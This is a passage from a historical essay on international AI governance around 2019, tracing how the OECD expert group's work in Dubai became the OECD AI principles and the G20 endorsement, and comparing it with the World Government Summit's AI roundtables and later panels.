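According to Juárez Mojica, who gives the most detailed account of the meeting, the members reviewed the whole draft of their principles and approved it "in general". In Mexico's Congress, that phrase means that legislators accept a bill as a whole but may still change individual articles, so he may have meant that some wording remained open. On a page about a session at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), the OECD later wrote that the group had completed its recommendations in Dubai. A few days after the meeting, the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, cited it as a sign that the work was advancing quickly (*Remarks by Angel Gurría*).

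With the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik, Juárez Mojica also helped lead the subgroup that had to define AI. They wanted a technically sound definition that non-specialists could understand and that would remain valid as the technology changed. The subgroup presented a proposal in Dubai, with diagrams to go in an annex. The OECD later wrote that AIGO's understanding of an AI system had informed the draft recommendation.

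In the version that governments adopted, an AI system is one that runs on a machine and works towards objectives people have given it, by predicting, recommending or deciding things that affect a physical or virtual environment. This definition is easy to understand but too broad. It seems to include a thermostat, which decides when to turn on the heating to reach a temperature that a person has set.

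The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, after about four and a half years, partly to make clear that it covered generative AI. The new version adds "content" to the list of outputs and allows for implicit objectives, which suits chatbots better because nobody writes down every goal they acquire in training. It also requires the system to infer from its input how to produce an output, which probably excludes thermostats. The European Union used almost the same wording in its AI Act, so the question the subgroup worked on in Dubai now helps determine which products the law covers.

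### From the experts' text to the G20

The committee used the experts' text on the principles to write a draft recommendation, consulted other parts of the OECD, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019), a note from a civil-society member of AIGO, puts the approval at about 4 p.m. on the second day.

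On 22 May the OECD (2019) announced that its 36 member countries had adopted the principles together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The UAE was not among these 42 countries, even though it had hosted the experts' final meeting.

The recommendation has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
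- People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its results.
- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- The people and organisations responsible for them should be accountable.

In five further recommendations, the OECD calls on governments to invest in research, support the sharing of data and knowledge, adapt their regulations, prepare workers, and cooperate with each other. None of this is legally binding. In its press release, which also appeared as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD argued that such texts can still matter because its earlier privacy guidelines underlie many national laws.

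Ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the principles on 9 June, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Later that month the G20's leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are outside the OECD and had not signed in May.

All this took less than five months from the end of the Dubai meeting. AIGO had advantages over the roundtable. A committee of governments had asked for its advice, and AIGO's members had four meetings to improve a single text. The roundtable's participants had one day to cover fourteen topics, and only the host government had promised to do anything with the results.

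### Who went to both meetings

Juárez Mojica is the only person known for certain to have attended both AIGO's Dubai meeting and the roundtable. He could not have followed all of AIGO's discussions, because they overlapped with a UNESCO meeting he attended on the Friday afternoon.

Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union belonged to AIGO and contributed to Havrda's session at the roundtable. She may well have attended both meetings, but the membership list does not show who travelled to Dubai. The same uncertainty applies to two AIGO members with close ties to the roundtable's organisers, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society and Cyrus Hodes. Hodes had spoken for The Future Society as director of its AI Initiative in 2018, and the OECD listed him as an adviser to the UAE's AI minister. The IEEE and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR took part in both AIGO and the roundtable, but through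 different people as far as the names are known.

These links would have made it easy to pass ideas from one group to the other, but no known document shows that the roundtable changed the OECD's text. AIGO approved its draft the day before the roundtable met, so the roundtable could only have affected the committee's revisions over the next five weeks.

Similarities between the texts do not prove influence either. The OECD told governments to consider data trusts and controlled environments for testing AI, which resemble the data exchanges and regulatory sandboxes in the 2018 summary report. But Britain's financial regulator had opened a sandbox in 2016, and by 2018 the idea was common in discussions of technology policy.

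### The other meetings that week

UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology met the IEEE on the afternoon of 8 February. According to the World Government Summit's *A.I. Ethics Roundtable in Partnership with UNESCO & IEEE* (2019), they were to exchange information and frameworks because UNESCO wanted to lead the discussion of AI ethics within the United Nations. Juárez Mojica, an honorary member of the commission, described a narrower purpose, writing that they explored how to work together on a university consortium to promote ethics teaching for students and engineers. UNESCO later took a leading role, and its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

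The next afternoon the IEEE held a plenary with the Council on Extended Intelligence, which it had set up with the MIT Media Lab. The council wanted measures of prosperity that put people and the planet before profit and productivity, according to the World Government Summit's *Council on Extended Intelligence and IEEE Plenary* (2019). The 2018 roundtable had made a similar call for measures beyond gross domestic product.

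A session on a "global data commons", a pool of data that many organisations would contribute to and use under shared rules, also took place on 9 February. Participants discussed some 35 position papers on what was preventing such a commons. The main obstacle was access to good data, much of which sat in systems that could not work together, but there were also legal and regulatory problems. Emirates 24/7 reported that the UAE had led the development of a global data-sharing platform at the session, which was premature given that participants were still discussing these obstacles.

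Better technology would remove only some of these obstacles. Suppose two hospitals record blood sugar in different units, and only one has its patients' permission to share their records. Engineers could quickly convert the units, but the other hospital would still need its patients' permission. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage, even when sharing it would be easy and legal.

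Participants also wanted developing countries to get help processing data and building their own AI. Without that help, a commons could widen the gap between countries, because the companies with the most computing power would be best able to use data from everywhere else.

### Did the ministers meet?

The working groups were to present their results at a ministers' meeting on AI, scheduled for 08:00 to 10:00 on 11 February. The World Government Summit programme gives no names or agenda for the meeting, and no minister or participant is known to have described it. It is therefore uncertain whether the meeting took place and whether anyone presented the roundtable's results there.

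Enough suitable ministers were in Dubai to fill a panel, but Gurría and China's science and technology minister, Wang Zhigang, could have attended only the first part of the ministers' meeting, because they were due to speak in the main hall at 09:20 and 09:40 respectively. The programme for 12 February has no session on governing AI, so the ministers' meeting was the last scheduled opportunity for the working groups to report to governments at the summit.

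### How the agenda had changed

Any comparison with 2018 is incomplete because only one of that year's committees, on AI in the law, is known by name. The table compares the first roundtable's other known subjects, including those in its summary report, with the closest topics in 2019.

| Subject in 2018 | Closest topic in 2019 |
|---|---|
| AI in the legal system | AI in the judicial system, access to justice and legal practice |
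| AI in transport, healthcare, energy and finance | None |
| Trust in AI | Trust and AI narratives |
| Education, and the skills of people who deploy AI | Building capability for "smart" governance, which covers officials only |
| Privacy and data exchanges | The AI commons, which is mainly about sharing |
| Bias in algorithms | None, though explainable AI can help people find it |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Agile governance |
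| Fears about a truly sentient AI | Governance of AGI |

The organisers' clearest change was to drop four of the five fields in which the 2018 participants had discussed the use of AI. Privacy and bias also had no topic of their own, although the organisers had recommended both for further study. Participants could still raise these subjects under other headings, as they did with education.

Geopolitics, developing countries and the Sustainable Development Goals don't appear among the known subjects of 2018, but a committee whose name is lost may have discussed them. There is better evidence that an intergovernmental panel on AI and the AI commons were new topics, at least in the form they took. President Macron called for the panel in March 2018 and the proposal behind the commons dates from May 2018, both after the first roundtable.

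The organisers wanted "more implementable and practical solutions" from the second meeting, but the new agenda was not obviously more practical. A health ministry could probably do more with advice on AI in hospitals than with a discussion of geopolitics. The effort to be practical was more evident in the preparation, which included background papers and a second round of calls about action.

The roundtable may have had this aim because the OECD was already drafting principles, which left the roundtable free to concentrate on how to apply them. AIGO first met on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from TUAC, the unions' advisory committee to the OECD. The roundtable's preparations were due to start in October, which fits this explanation. Hodes and Miailhe also connected the two projects, so the organisers almost certainly knew what AIGO was doing.

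However, the organisers did not give this reason in their planning papers. They also still wanted the roundtable to produce a governance framework and become the world's authoritative forum, which would be odd if they had left the principles to the OECD. A simpler explanation is that the first meeting had ended with few clear answers, so the organisers promised something more concrete when they invited people back. The OECD's work may have encouraged them, but they had enough reason to change course without it.

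If they did hope to specialise in practical advice, the OECD was soon competing with them. In November 2019 it held a session called "from Principles to Practice" at the Internet Governance Forum and previewed an online observatory of national AI policies, which it launched the following February.

### The intergovernmental panel

The UAE government wrote in its national strategy that the intergovernmental panel it hoped for should help governments and companies understand AI and support future regulation "in a more tangible and enforceable manner". It wanted to work with France on this.

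The French and Canadian plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020 with the OECD as its host. In July 2024 the partnership combined with the OECD's own work on AI. By February 2026 it had 46 member countries, according to the OECD. Saudi Arabia had just joined, but the UAE was not a member.

The UAE played a larger part in the events that led to the United Nations' scientific panel. At the 2024 summit, Al Olama appeared in a session on the UN's advisory body on AI, according to the World Governments Summit's *H.E. Omar AlOlama*. He was a member of that body, which recommended the panel in September 2024, almost a year before the General Assembly created it. Governments are free to ignore the panel's findings, so the UAE government's hope for something more enforceable has not been met.

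### The annual roundtable

The organisers had planned to hold the roundtable every year, but there is no sign of a third meeting in the series. The summit returned to the subject in 2024 with an Artificial Intelligence Forum and, on 14 February, a roundtable called "Towards a Future of Responsible AI", according to the World Governments Summit's *Prof. Eric Xing* (2024).

The 2024 roundtable lasted two and a half hours, and the UAE government white paper lists 33 delegates, including ministers and the heads of Nvidia and Palantir. Al Olama wrote in his foreword that experts from non-governmental organisations took part, but no delegate is listed as representing a union or a campaign group. Both unions and non-profits had taken part in 2019. Ministers and chief executives can act on what they agree, which the 2019 experts mostly could not, but people who might lose their jobs to AI had nobody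 there to represent them.

The delegates thought it more practical to regulate how people use AI than what goes into building it. They also called for a global ethical code, though they noted that about 160 sets of ethical guidelines for AI already existed. Another code would probably have added little. The 2019 organisers had come closer to the real difficulty by asking for solutions governments could put into practice.
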